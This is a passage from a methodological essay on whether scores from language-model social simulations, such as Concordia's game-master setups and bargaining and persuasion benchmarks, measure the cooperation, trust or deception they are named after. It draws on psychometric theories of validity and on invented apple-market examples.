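# Construct validity of social simulations with language-model agents

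## What the simulations are and what it means to measure a social construct

A social simulation with language-model agents is a computer experiment in which several artificial actors talk, trade or vote in a setting that a researcher has written. A language model generates what each actor says and does. Researchers use these simulations to study cooperation, trust, persuasion and deception, and they report the results as scores, such as the share of cooperative moves, the price of a deal or the number of false statements. Construct validity is the extent to which such a score measures the concept it is named after. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s, when they faced the same question about tests of personality and ability.

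A language model is a machine-learning system that developers train to predict the next word in a sequence. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text is largely a product of people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at reproducing what people do with words. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and adjusts what it does next. They describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, keeps track of state and starts the next round of the loop. Two agents can share a model and behave differently because their harnesses differ, so an agent's score always reflects the model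 and the harness together.

Social scientists have simulated societies with agent-based models for decades. Before language models, the actors in these simulations were often simple maximisers of a reward, and the environment consisted of a few variables. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind that lets a language model supply much of the detail of both the actors and the environment. A Concordia agent contains components, such as a memory, a plan, or an answer to the question of what kind of person the agent is. Many components supply context, and exactly one turns that context into an action. The agent needs no numerical reward, because the model continues the text in a way that fits the character and its past. A game master, which designers also build from components,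 determines the results of the agents' actions.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes two merchants haggling over apples in the Concordia Contest, a competition for language-model agents. One seller, Maeve Parsnipvale, tells her customer that she paid two coins apiece and would be "willing to let them go for one and a half". A summary in the paper describes her conduct as a balance of assertiveness and flexibility. She may be selling at a loss, out of generosity or because she has to, or she may be bluffing and have paid only one coin. The model may also have imitated a haggler's concession without relating the two numbers at all. A study that counts the deal as cooperation, or the claim as deception, assumes one of these readings, and her line alone does not establish which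 is right.

### Modelling people and evaluating agents

Vezhnevets and colleagues sort the users of such simulations by what they are after, with names adapted from the theory of tabletop role-playing games. A Simulationist wants a model of real social processes, good enough to predict them or to ask what would have happened otherwise. An Evaluationist wants to know which AI system does better, and under what conditions. (There is also the Dramatist, who wants a good story and need not measure anything.)

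The Simulationist judges a simulation by comparing it with people. For the apple market to stand in for a human one, its prices, failed deals and response to a bad harvest have to resemble those of human traders. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models, adds that the resemblance has to hold under changes that don't affect the construct, such as a new prompt format or a different human sample. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) treats correlation with aggregate human data as insufficient and calls for audits of the mechanism, including the rules of interaction and the information each agent sees.

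By that standard, the evidence in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) is preliminary. Its agents bargained over prices in text and showed concession patterns, reciprocity and strategic delays familiar from human commerce. The paper concludes that large models have internalised broad negotiation heuristics. That may be right, but models that had only absorbed many written accounts of haggling might show the same patterns. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the agents in a market unlike the ones in those accounts.

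For the Evaluationist, it doesn't matter whether agents resemble people. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has agents run a business. One of its scores is the share of each bargaining range that they keep when buying from suppliers. An agent that accepts the opening quote scores 0.50. Of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 the least, at 0.596. The ranking doesn't depend on what a human buyer would have kept. An agent that bargained better than any human would be an interesting result in this benchmark but a defect in a simulation of a human market.

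The Evaluationist still needs construct validity as soon as they give the score a name. "Share of the range kept" is close to a plain description. "Negotiation skill" implies that the agent would also do well with other goods and other counterparts. The benchmark's own results give some reason for caution about that, because a model's rank could shift by as many as thirteen places depending on the type of supplier. Calling the score "fairness" or "trustworthiness" would require a different kind of evidence.

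Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that one scenario seldom serves both evaluation and modelling equally well. An evaluation gives every merchant the same money and costs, so that only the agents differ. A model of a market needs money and costs to vary as they do among real traders, and probably needs old debts and grudges too.

### Why repeated runs are not enough

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that the tester assumes shows in their performance. Simulation studies extend the idea to agents. An indicator is something a study can observe and count, and the construct always means more than the indicator. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not accept hours since feeding as its equivalent, because that measure ignores how much energy the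 animal has spent. Similarly, a low price is only an indicator of generosity, since a merchant may also sell apples at a low price because they will rot tomorrow.

A simple decomposition separates the ways in which a score can miss. Let $X_{ij}$ be the score of merchant $i$ in run $j$:

$$X_{ij} = C_i + S_i + E_{ij}$$

$C_i$ is the merchant's standing on the construct. $S_i$ is systematic error, everything else that pushes this merchant's score the same way run after run. $E_{ij}$ is random error, which changes from run to run and averages to zero. Over $n$ independent runs the mean score is

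$$\bar{X}_i = C_i + S_i + \bar{E}_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar{E}_i) = \sigma^2/n$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error in a single run. More runs shrink the last term towards nothing. They leave $S_i$ exactly as large as it was.

Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose the score is the share of the bargaining range that a merchant secures, the construct is bargaining skill, and Maeve would get 0.50 on skill alone. She always makes the first offer, which adds 0.10 to her score, and single runs scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.20. After four runs the standard error is 0.10, and her average could plausibly fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.80. After four hundred runs the standard error is 0.01, so the researcher has a narrow interval around 0.60, although Maeve's skill alone would earn her 0.50. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*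 reports that the side that opens does have a systematic edge, and that early offers explain most of the variance in the final deal.

Changing the design can sometimes correct for an error that repetition cannot. If Maeve opens in half the runs and answers in the other half, and one position helps her as much as the other hurts her, the effect averages out. If every merchant in the study opens, each number is too high by the same amount, so comparisons between merchants still hold. Errors that nobody has thought of are harder to correct for. Lin describes an experiment in which relabelling two moral options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent preferences. A researcher who had run only one version a thousand times could have found stable answers and missed the effect of the labels.

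Stability of that kind is part of what psychologists call reliability, the freedom of a score from random error. If the three parts of the score are uncorrelated across merchants, reliability is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(C)+\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The numerator of the reliability ratio includes variance from systematic error as well as from the construct, so a score can be almost perfectly reliable without measuring the intended construct. But low reliability does limit validity. According to Lin, a measure's observed correlation with an outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.40 caps the correlation at about 0.63.

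Repeating the same prompt tests only one aspect of reliability. Lin also asks whether differently worded versions of a test agree and whether the items within a test are consistent with one another. Language models have trouble with both; some endorse "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" in the same questionnaire. Repetition overstates reliability most when the sampling temperature is zero, because the model then always picks the most probable next word and its outputs barely vary. Those outputs may also be unrepresentative of the model in ordinary use. A thousand runs describe one model's distribution of outputs more precisely, but an analysis that treats them as a thousand independent people will report confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

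Averaging over different instruments is more promising, since their errors may go in different directions. Kearns makes this case for AI benchmarks, but his analysis also shows that averaging doesn't remove errors that all the instruments share. When researchers extract a common factor from many benchmark scores, it often turns out to be a proxy for model size.

### What counts as evidence

Suppose a study of the apple market reports the merchants' cooperativeness, meaning their willingness to give up some of their own gain for the good of both sides. The study measures it by whether the deal closes and how far each merchant moves from the opening price.

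The weakest support is face validity, the impression that a measure looks right. Ivy Mossheart, another merchant in the contest, sounds cooperative when she asks, "A fair price for both of us, wouldn't you say?" But people also say such things while overcharging, and the impression is even weaker evidence here because a system trained on human text will sound like most things one asks it to be. Lin complains that much current research stops at face validity, taking text about ethical dilemmas as proof of moral reasoning.

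Content evidence concerns how well a test covers the construct. Cronbach and Meehl require the tester to define a universe of relevant items and sample from it systematically. Haggling over a single price covers little of cooperation, because once a deal is certain, one merchant can gain only at the other's expense. A fuller test would give the merchants promises to keep, information to share and perhaps a common stall to maintain. An indicator can also be relevant but uninformative. In *E-Commerce Bench*, every model reached agreement in at least 96% of the honest negotiations it concluded, so the agreement rate could not be used to distinguish between models.

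Evidence is convergent when measures of the same construct agree, and agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have less in common. If merchants who concede readily also disclose bruises on the fruit, this supports interpreting both behaviors as cooperativeness. Agreement provides much less support if a single language model rates the same transcripts twice under two headings. Evidence of convergence has been uneven for language models. Lin cites work in which a model scored low on an extraversion questionnaire and then wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios, and dialogue experiments in which chatbots' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with how users perceived them.

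Discriminant evidence is the absence of correlations that should be absent. A cooperativeness score should not correlate with message length or skill at arithmetic. It also should not depend much on which company built the other merchant's model, but *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* found that agreement rates rise significantly when both sides come from the same model family. The paper attributes this to shared biases that make proposals easier to interpret and accept. If so, a study that treats closed deals as a sign of cooperativeness is partly measuring whether the models come from the same family. Cronbach and Meehl show how to roughly estimate the share of a test's variance that is irrelevant to the construct. In their example, a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which creativity by definition excludes, so at least 16% of the test's reliable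 variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a relevant laboratory task would suggest a tentative minimum of 36% for the share due to creativity, which would then lie between 36% and 84%. They wanted estimates like this to replace the verdict that a test "is valid".

Predictive evidence shows whether a score forecasts something later or elsewhere, such as whether the merchant who conceded today delivers the apples on Thursday as promised. Lin reports one success, an indirect test of sentiment whose scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text that the models went on to write. He also reports a puzzling result from simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders a participant to give electric shocks to a learner. Models instructed to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality instruction. Lin treats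 this as the reverse of the expected relation. That is right if agreeableness means going along with authority, but if it means reluctance to hurt people, the result is what we should expect. Choosing between these meanings requires a theory of agreeableness, because correlations alone can't settle it.

### Meaning from a network, or a cause inside the agent

Cronbach and Meehl thought only such a theory could give a construct its meaning. They called it a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws that connect observable quantities to one another, constructs to observables, and constructs to other constructs. The laws may be statistical and the network may be sketchy, but some of the laws must involve observable quantities. Learning more about anxiety means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more definite. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores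 behave as the network predicts.

Their worked example begins with a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation. But an investigator who calls the test a measure of proneness to anxiety has to consider that it might measure academic aspiration instead. The scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but negligibly with social class and vocational aim, which makes the aspiration explanation less plausible.

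For the apple market, a small network around trust might contain three predictions: a trusting buyer accepts claims about the fruit that she cannot check, she accepts fewer after catching the seller in a lie, and her acceptance does not depend on how long the seller's messages are. Any of these predictions can fail, and when one does, Cronbach and Meehl concede, nothing in the data shows whether the test or the theory is at fault. Two researchers also have to accept the same network before they can agree on what a result means. If one uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not.

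Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes don't establish either condition. They think validation should instead study the processes by which the attribute affects the scores.

Two buyers can have the same record in the market, both taking the seller's word until they catch a lie and growing wary afterwards. In one buyer, the model computes something like an estimate of the seller's honesty and uses it to decide. In the other, the model makes no such estimate, but friendly wording in the prompt makes acceptance likely and the mention of a lie makes refusal likely. On the causal account, the acceptance rate measures trust only in the first buyer. Telling the two apart requires finding out how the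 agent reaches its decisions, by examining the text its components pass along and also what the model computes. A defender of networks can answer that a wide enough network would separate them, since an honest but curt seller should win over the buyer who estimates honesty and fail with the one who responds to tone. This can work, but only if someone has thought to test a curt seller.

The condition that the attribute exists is just as demanding. Lin applies it to a model that endorses the sentence "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes a persistent self and bodily consequences of threat, and nobody has established these for current models. An anxiety questionnaire can therefore have good statistics even if it is unclear what, if anything, the score refers to. Lin proposes defining computational analogs, versions of a construct that keep its explanatory role without assuming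 a human mechanism. A merchant's "trust" might then be whatever internal quantity tracks a partner's reliability and governs how much the merchant relies on that partner's claims. Attributing this kind of trust to an agent assumes less than attributing human trust, but it is still a claim about the agent's internal workings.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test to learn how they arrive at their scores. They noted that if pupils fail a mathematics test because they misread the questions, the low score doesn't show that they are poor at mathematics. They treated such observations as one kind of evidence among many, whereas Borsboom and colleagues argue that validation should study the process that produces the scores.

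### The 2026 case for networks

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that research on language models should return to Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity. He writes about benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning, but his argument also applies to social constructs.

Freiesleben finds the causal account too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble reasoning. A defender of the account could point to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a model that produce its behaviour. Freiesleben replies that its results mostly concern narrow topics, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and do not yet map internal structure onto complex capabilities.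 The defender could instead conclude that models have no measurable capabilities, but Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talking about capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do. The remaining option is to treat a capability as the behaviour itself. But behaviour in one kind of task does not cause behaviour in another, so the causal account would then reduce to a pattern of associations, much as in a network.

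He also considers the account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, for whom validity means that the inferences people draw from a score, and the uses they make of it, are justified. Their account avoids the question of whether the construct exists, but Freiesleben thinks it gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means, which is the unsettled question.

He proposes reversing the usual order of work. Researchers would first write down the network, then build and check a test for each narrow task in it. They would then combine those tests into a capability score and check whether the correlations across many models match the network's predictions. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities. In his example, he expects reasoning to rise with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence. When data and theory conflict, he would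 usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is less mature than the theory.

Borrowing from human psychology is the easiest part to criticize, and Freiesleben concedes that the nomological network for a language model may turn out to differ from the human one. He defends human theory as a starting point because readers will take a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. But the human theory may be less well established than this suggests. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists ever tested their measures against a nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Someone who studies trust between simulated merchants may also have no theory comparable to Cattell–Horn–Carroll to borrow.

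Freiesleben sees an advantage in being able to give one model any number of tests, which is hard to do with people. But if larger models do better at nearly everything, as Kearns's results suggest, scores on different tests will correlate across models whether or not the constructs are related. Convergent checks then become too easy to pass, and discriminant checks fail for reasons unrelated to the construct. A comparison across merchants that run on different models would have to control for model size before its correlations could be evidence about trust.

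Freiesleben argues that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. He does not claim that a good fit proves a cause. A trust score that rises with message length and stays the same after a detected lie therefore fails on both accounts. A score that behaves as predicted can be called a measure of trust on Cronbach and Meehl's terms, but Borsboom and colleagues would still want to know which of the two buyers produced it.

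## How a game master turns what agents say into events and scores

When Maeve Parsnipvale offers her apples for one and a half coins, her offer is only a sentence. In Concordia, the game master has to settle whether the customer heard it, whether he agreed and how many coins changed hands before the offer can become a sale, a profit and a score. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library and took the term "game master" from tabletop role-playing games, where one participant narrates the world and rules on what the players attempt.

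### One turn at the apple stall

In the 2023 version, a turn runs roughly as follows. The details of the market are invented for illustration.

1. The game master updates its own components and sends Maeve the part of the world that she may see: her stall, her basket and her purse, but not the customer's purse.
2. This text enters Maeve's memory. Her context components query the memory and the language model, and each returns a short statement, such as "Maeve is a careful trader" or "Maeve wants to sell out by noon".
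3. The game master asks her for an action. The request sets the wording of the question and the form of the answer, which can be free text, a choice from a list or a number. Her acting component combines the statements, and the model continues the text: "Maeve offers the apples at one and a half coins each."
4. The game master gathers what its own components report about places, money and goods, works through some intermediate questions and writes an event statement. It might write that Maeve made her offer and the customer accepted, or that she made her offer and the customer looked doubtful.
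5. The event statement goes into the game master's memory, and an inventory component moves the coins and apples. If Maeve has tried to sell apples she doesn't have, the game master tells her that the action was invalid.
6. The game master sends an observation to everyone who noticed the event, checks whether the episode should end and turns to the next actor.

Three of these steps are draws from a language model $p$:

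$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)), \qquad e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}^{GM}_t), a_t), \qquad o^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}^{GM}_{t+1}))$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action, $e_t$ the event statement and $o^i_{t+1}$ what agent $i$ observes next. $\mathbf{z}_t$ and $\mathbf{z}^{GM}_t$ are the component statements of the agent and the game master, and each $f$ arranges these statements into a prompt. Only $a_t$ comes from Maeve, so a score computed from $e_t$, or from coins that moved because of $e_t$, measures her and the game master together.

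In their 2025 revision, Vezhnevets and colleagues limited every actor to one action per step. But an action is a piece of text, and Maeve's might contain an offer, a false claim about her costs and a friendly gesture. The game master has to decide which of these had an effect. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* identifies the same difficulty in simulations that run on free conversation, where a single utterance can mix narration, intention and action, making it unclear which parts are only talk and which change the simulated world.

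### Rules in code, rulings by the model, and the order of play

Designers choose how much of the game master's ruling to leave to the language model. In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that the game master's most important responsibility is to ground experimental variables. A grounded variable is a quantity, such as money or votes, that the simulation tracks and checks, typically in Python code. Components can also contain a differential equation or a finite state machine, as long as they can report their state in words. Designers can instead write no rules and accept whatever the model invents, but most environments combine the two approaches.

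Even when code tracks the money, a recorded sale may exist only because the model narrated it. This can happen if the inventory component reads the transfer from the event statement, even though the ledger's arithmetic will be correct. A stricter design would ask the customer agent to accept or refuse the sale, and code would move the coins if the agent accepts. The design in *Doing Things with Words* (2025), a Concordia study, is partly similar. Its agents choose their actions from multiple-choice options, but a component of the simulation then determines whether an action affects other agents and how.

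If strict rules determine most of what happens, however, the agents risk merely narrating dynamics that the researcher specified in advance, according to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. For example, a coded rule that customers accept any price below two coins is easy to audit, but it prevents researchers from learning from the simulation whether flattery sells apples.

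In Concordia, an engine controls the order of play by calling on each actor to observe and act. With the sequential engine, actors take turns in an order that the designer fixes or the game master generates during play, which suits haggling. With the simultaneous engine, everyone acts within the same time step, as when traders submit sealed orders. The asynchronous mode lets actors act at any time, as people do on social media. The choice matters for bargaining scores because whoever opens the negotiation has a systematic advantage. Sealed orders remove the advantage that sequential play necessarily gives to one actor, but they also remove the concessions that a study of cooperation might want to count.

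In the 2023 version, actors who shared a time step still moved one after another within it. An option to run their turns concurrently made the simulation much faster but often led to inconsistencies. For example, two customers might both buy the last apple, and the game master would then have to decide which of them got it. The documentation included a warning that users enabled this option at their own risk.

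### Three purposes, three game masters

The Evaluationist, the Dramatist and the Simulationist need different rulings from a game master. For an evaluation, Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend standardised scenarios, explicit measures of success, controlled novelty and matches against different populations of partners. Each merchant should therefore meet customers who respond by the same rules. For a drama, they suggest resolution mechanisms that favour a satisfying story over consistent procedure. The game master may tell an antagonist, but not the protagonist, about events planned for the third act. At the apple stall, it could delay the sale because a quick agreement would be dull. For a simulation, events should follow from causes that theory or data support, such as the harvest, the merchant's costs and the customer's budget.

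Concordia's designers warn against serving two purposes with one scenario, and the warning also applies to rulings. Flexible rulings that improve a story may undermine the physical consistency that a Simulationist needs. The designers do not think the library itself has to be limited to one purpose. They compare it to a game engine, which can produce a shooter or a puzzle game, but not easily a good game that is both. Each scenario needs a primary purpose, and Concordia supplies ready-made configurations as starting points. A study that starts from one of these inherits its way of ruling, so it should report which configuration it used.

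The designers also distinguish prediction from simulation within the Simulationist's work. A forecast can be accurate without any insight into the process behind it. Suppose the game master was trained on enough text about markets to narrate a plausible price whatever the merchants say. Its prices might match real ones, but a researcher could still learn nothing from them about whether trust between buyer and seller affects the price.

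### When the environment produces the construct

Persuasion is the clearest case. If the game master writes that the customer was convinced, a persuasion score goes up, although no customer agent has made a decision. The chance that merchant $i$ succeeds is then

$$P(\text{success})_i = \sum_a \pi_i(a)\, g(a)$$

where $\pi_i(a)$ is how often the merchant makes appeal $a$ and $g(a)$ is how often the game master rules that it works. Suppose, with invented figures, that Maeve appeals to friendship 80% of the time and to quality 20% of the time, and that Ivy Mossheart does the reverse. Under a game master that lets friendship succeed 70% of the time and quality 40%, Maeve scores 0.64 and Ivy 0.46. Swap the two success rates and the scores swap as well. Neither merchant has changed. Within a study that uses one game master, its taste in arguments is a systematic error that no number of repeated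 runs will remove. Scoring can add another model's judgement, as in the Concordia Contest, where, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, a language-model-based reward model scored agents on outcomes that the game master had generated.

A game master's bias toward outcomes that make good stories could distort cooperation scores. It might reconcile two quarrelling merchants because stories often end that way, and the study would record more cooperation than the merchants' own choices produced. This risk is plausible for any model trained on large amounts of fiction, but its size is unknown.

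Measures of deception and trust are less valid if the game master leaks private information to the players. The game master needs a record of what Maeve paid for her apples, and the state from which it writes the customer's observations may include that figure. Concordia lets designers limit what each component reveals to each player, for instance by showing players only their own location, but a careless phrase can still leak the information. If the customer reads that Maeve "falsely claims to have paid two coins", his refusal is not evidence that he can detect a lie. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations in which a single model with access to all the information wrote every character's part with simulations in which the characters held private information. The models of that time did better in the first kind and struggled in the second, which is more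 realistic, so a leak would tend to make agents look more capable than they are.

The game master may also run on the same model as the agents. If shared biases explain why bargaining agents from the same model family agree more easily, a game master from that family might also be unusually likely to accept their arguments, but this has not been tested.

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, document how an incidental feature of an environment can create the state that a study wants to induce. They used Concordia, with Gemma 2 for every model call, to build agents from three psychological theories. In cognitive dissonance theory, conflict between a person's thoughts and actions causes discomfort, and the person changes an attitude to relieve it. Self-consistency theory restricts this to conflicts that threaten the person's view of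 themselves as moral or competent. In self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from what they see themselves do. The agents went through versions of classic experiments, including one in which a participant performs a tedious task and is then offered money to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable.

Early versions placed every agent in the same setting, such as a local café, just before the laboratory appointment. This often caused unintended conflict in the agents built on dissonance, because a public place clashed with some characters' needs or personalities. The researchers fixed this by letting each agent generate its own starting place, such as a home or a workplace. If they had missed the problem, they might have attributed dissonance caused by the setting to the experimental task.

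The researchers adjusted the environments by hand until the expected effects appeared reliably. They regard this as a proper part of the method because it exposes conditions that the original theories left unstated. This is a fair defence, and psychologists also pilot their procedures, but an effect that guided the adjustments is no longer an independent test of the finished simulation. The same experiments were more persuasive when run with a minimal agent that had none of the theory-specific reasoning steps. Its attitudes did not change in any condition, so the environment alone was not enough to produce the effect, although the theory-driven agents may still have needed that particular environment to show it.

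### Exposure and scheduling as part of the model

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* proposes writing such environmental choices into a formal definition of the simulator. It calls the result an environment-involved Markov game. In a Markov game, several actors choose actions, and the next state depends only on the current state and those actions. Since each agent here receives its own observation and need not see the whole state, the game is also partially observable. Let $s_t$ stand for the environment, the social network and any outside conditions at time $t$. One round is then

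$$
\begin{aligned}
(o_t^{1:N}, v_t) &\sim \mathrm{Vis}(\cdot \mid s_t) && \text{who sees what}\\
I_t &= \mathrm{Sch}(s_t) && \text{who may act}\\
a_t^i &\sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i), \quad i \in I_t && \text{what they do}\\
m_{t+1}^i &= U_i(s_t, v_t, o_t^i, a_t^i, m_t^i) && \text{what they retain}\\
s_{t+1} &\sim \mathrm{Tr}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^{1:N}) && \text{what happens}
\end{aligned}
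$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $v_t$ records who was exposed to what, $m_t^i$ is agent $i$'s mental state, including its memory, and $\ell_i$ is its language-model configuration. The researcher scripts the outside conditions in $s_t$. The full definition adds a distribution over starting conditions and a reward function that represents each agent's incentives.

Concordia's engine corresponds to the scheduler $\mathrm{Sch}$. The game master's observations correspond to the visibility mechanism $\mathrm{Vis}$, and its event statements and variable updates correspond to the transition $\mathrm{Tr}$. A single model prompt may do two of these jobs, which is easier to notice with this notation. For the game to be Markov, $s_t$ would also have to include the game master's entire memory, since an old quarrel stored there can affect the current ruling.

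As written, the definition gives the update $U_i$ the whole of $s_t$ as input, so an agent's beliefs could change in response to facts it never observed. A study of trust or deception would need to restrict the update to the agent's previous state, its observation and its own action.

The paper also distinguishes information that exists from information an agent knows. If a designer puts news of a bad harvest into every merchant's prompt, all of them know it from the start. In a real market, some merchants would hear late or not at all, and those who heard early could profit. Researchers who gave everyone the news might then mistake the absence of profiteering for fairness.

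*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that the environment would still need attention even if agents were much more human-like, because better agents do not determine how information spreads or how rules are enforced. It also responds to the objection that formal rules bring back the rigidity of older simulations, arguing that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and scheduling code, where they are harder to inspect. This is a convincing reason to disclose those assumptions, but it doesn't establish how large their effects are.

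### Can the protocol dominate the result?

The paper uses citations and argument to support its claim that interaction protocols, scheduling and initial information can dominate a simulation's results. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements. In one of its simulations, 100 agents with fixed opinions used a small social network for 15 rounds. In each round, the activated agents saw their neighbours' recent posts and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers changed one feature at a time, with 30 runs per condition, and measured stance assortativity, the tendency of agents to interact with others who share their opinion. The table shows how much assortativity changed.

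| Feature changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that an agent is activated | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Number of posts in the recommendation feed | 0.001 (n.s.) | 0.010 (n.s.) | 0.015 | 0.008 (n.s.) |
| Length of memory | 0.009 (n.s.) | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Persona as bullet points or as prose | 0.194 | 0.002 (n.s.) | 0.035 | 0.023 (n.s.) |

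*n.s. = not statistically significant.*

Activation probability, a scheduling choice, affected the result for all four models. It had a larger effect than persona format for three of them, but for GPT-5.2 persona format had almost three times the effect of activation probability. Feed size, which governs exposure, had little effect for any model. Scheduling can therefore matter more than persona format, at least for some models and this outcome, but the results do not show that protocol matters more in general. The ranking also depends on how much the researchers changed each feature, and activation probabilities and persona formats have no common scale.

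Ye and colleagues also ran a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points against four scripted opponents, and by 75 points when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. For DeepSeek V3.2, the shift was about 9 points smaller between two agents than against the scripts. The size of a treatment effect can thus depend on which opponent the environment provides.

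### Changing only the game master

Neither of these simulations had a game master, so they cannot show how much a game master's rulings matter. A direct test would keep the agents, their prompts and the starting state fixed and replace only the game master. No published experiment appears to have done this cleanly.

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, comes closest to testing whether game masters with different aims rule differently on the same action. Six Concordia agents traded materials, built houses and sold their skills, while the game master set taxes to promote either equality or productivity. Dizaji tested each aim under three systems of government. When the aim was equality, the agents seemed to build most under the system in which the game master alone decided how to invest the taxes. When it was productivity, they seemed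 to build most when each agent decided for itself. Dizaji ran each condition only once, so these differences may be noise. Changing the aim also changed the taxes the agents faced, so even a real difference in building would not show that the game masters ruled differently on the same action in the same world.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents in a social-deduction game, uses a design from a neighbouring field that could be adapted for this. The researchers played thirty games, saved the state at the start of each game day and replayed the day with one speaker's language rewritten. They also replayed each saved state without rewriting to measure how much the outcome varied on its own, since the model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

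In the apple market, a researcher could save the state just after Maeve makes her offer, then submit the offer to several game masters. One might use a different model and another a different ruling prompt. Repeated runs with the original game master would show how much the results vary by chance. Comparing the immediate rulings would isolate the game master's judgement. Continuing each branch with the same agents would then show how much a different ruling changes their later behaviour.

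With several merchants, the scores could be separated into

$$Y_{igj} = \mu + A_i + G_g + (AG)_{ig} + E_{igj}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $A_i$ is what merchant $i$ contributes under all game masters, $G_g$ is the general leniency of game master $g$, and $E_{igj}$ is the noise in run $j$. Leniency raises or lowers everyone's score equally and leaves comparisons between merchants intact. The interaction $(AG)_{ig}$ does the damage, because it represents a game master's favour towards a particular merchant's style. In the invented persuasion example, Maeve and Ivy both average 0.55 across the two game masters, so the entire gap of 0.18 under either one is interaction. A study with a single game master would report that gap as a difference in persuasiveness.

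Even if several game masters produce the same outcomes, they might share a bias, especially if their models were trained on similar text. At least one condition should therefore avoid using a narrating model to decide the outcome, for instance by having a human play the customer and choose whether to buy.

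## Whether roles and treatments are what the study calls them

Even when a human plays the customer, a study has to show that its merchants fit their descriptions. It may call Maeve a self-interested seller because her role instruction contains those words, but the description is wrong if the words "self-interested" don't affect how she bargains. The study may also introduce a market rule as a treatment, meaning a change that the researcher makes in one condition and not in another. It may then attribute every difference between the conditions to the rule, which is a mistake if something else changed too.

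A role instruction can also have too much effect. If the prompt tells Maeve to distrust every customer, her refusals show that the model follows instructions, but they reveal little about how distrust arises in a market.

### Roles that dictate the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out six conditions for simulations used to make claims about human groups. The acronym stands for profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Agents should differ from one another, respond to what other agents do, and remember their earlier experiences. Researchers should give them only the instructions that the task requires, keep the hypothesis from them, and compare the results with data about people.

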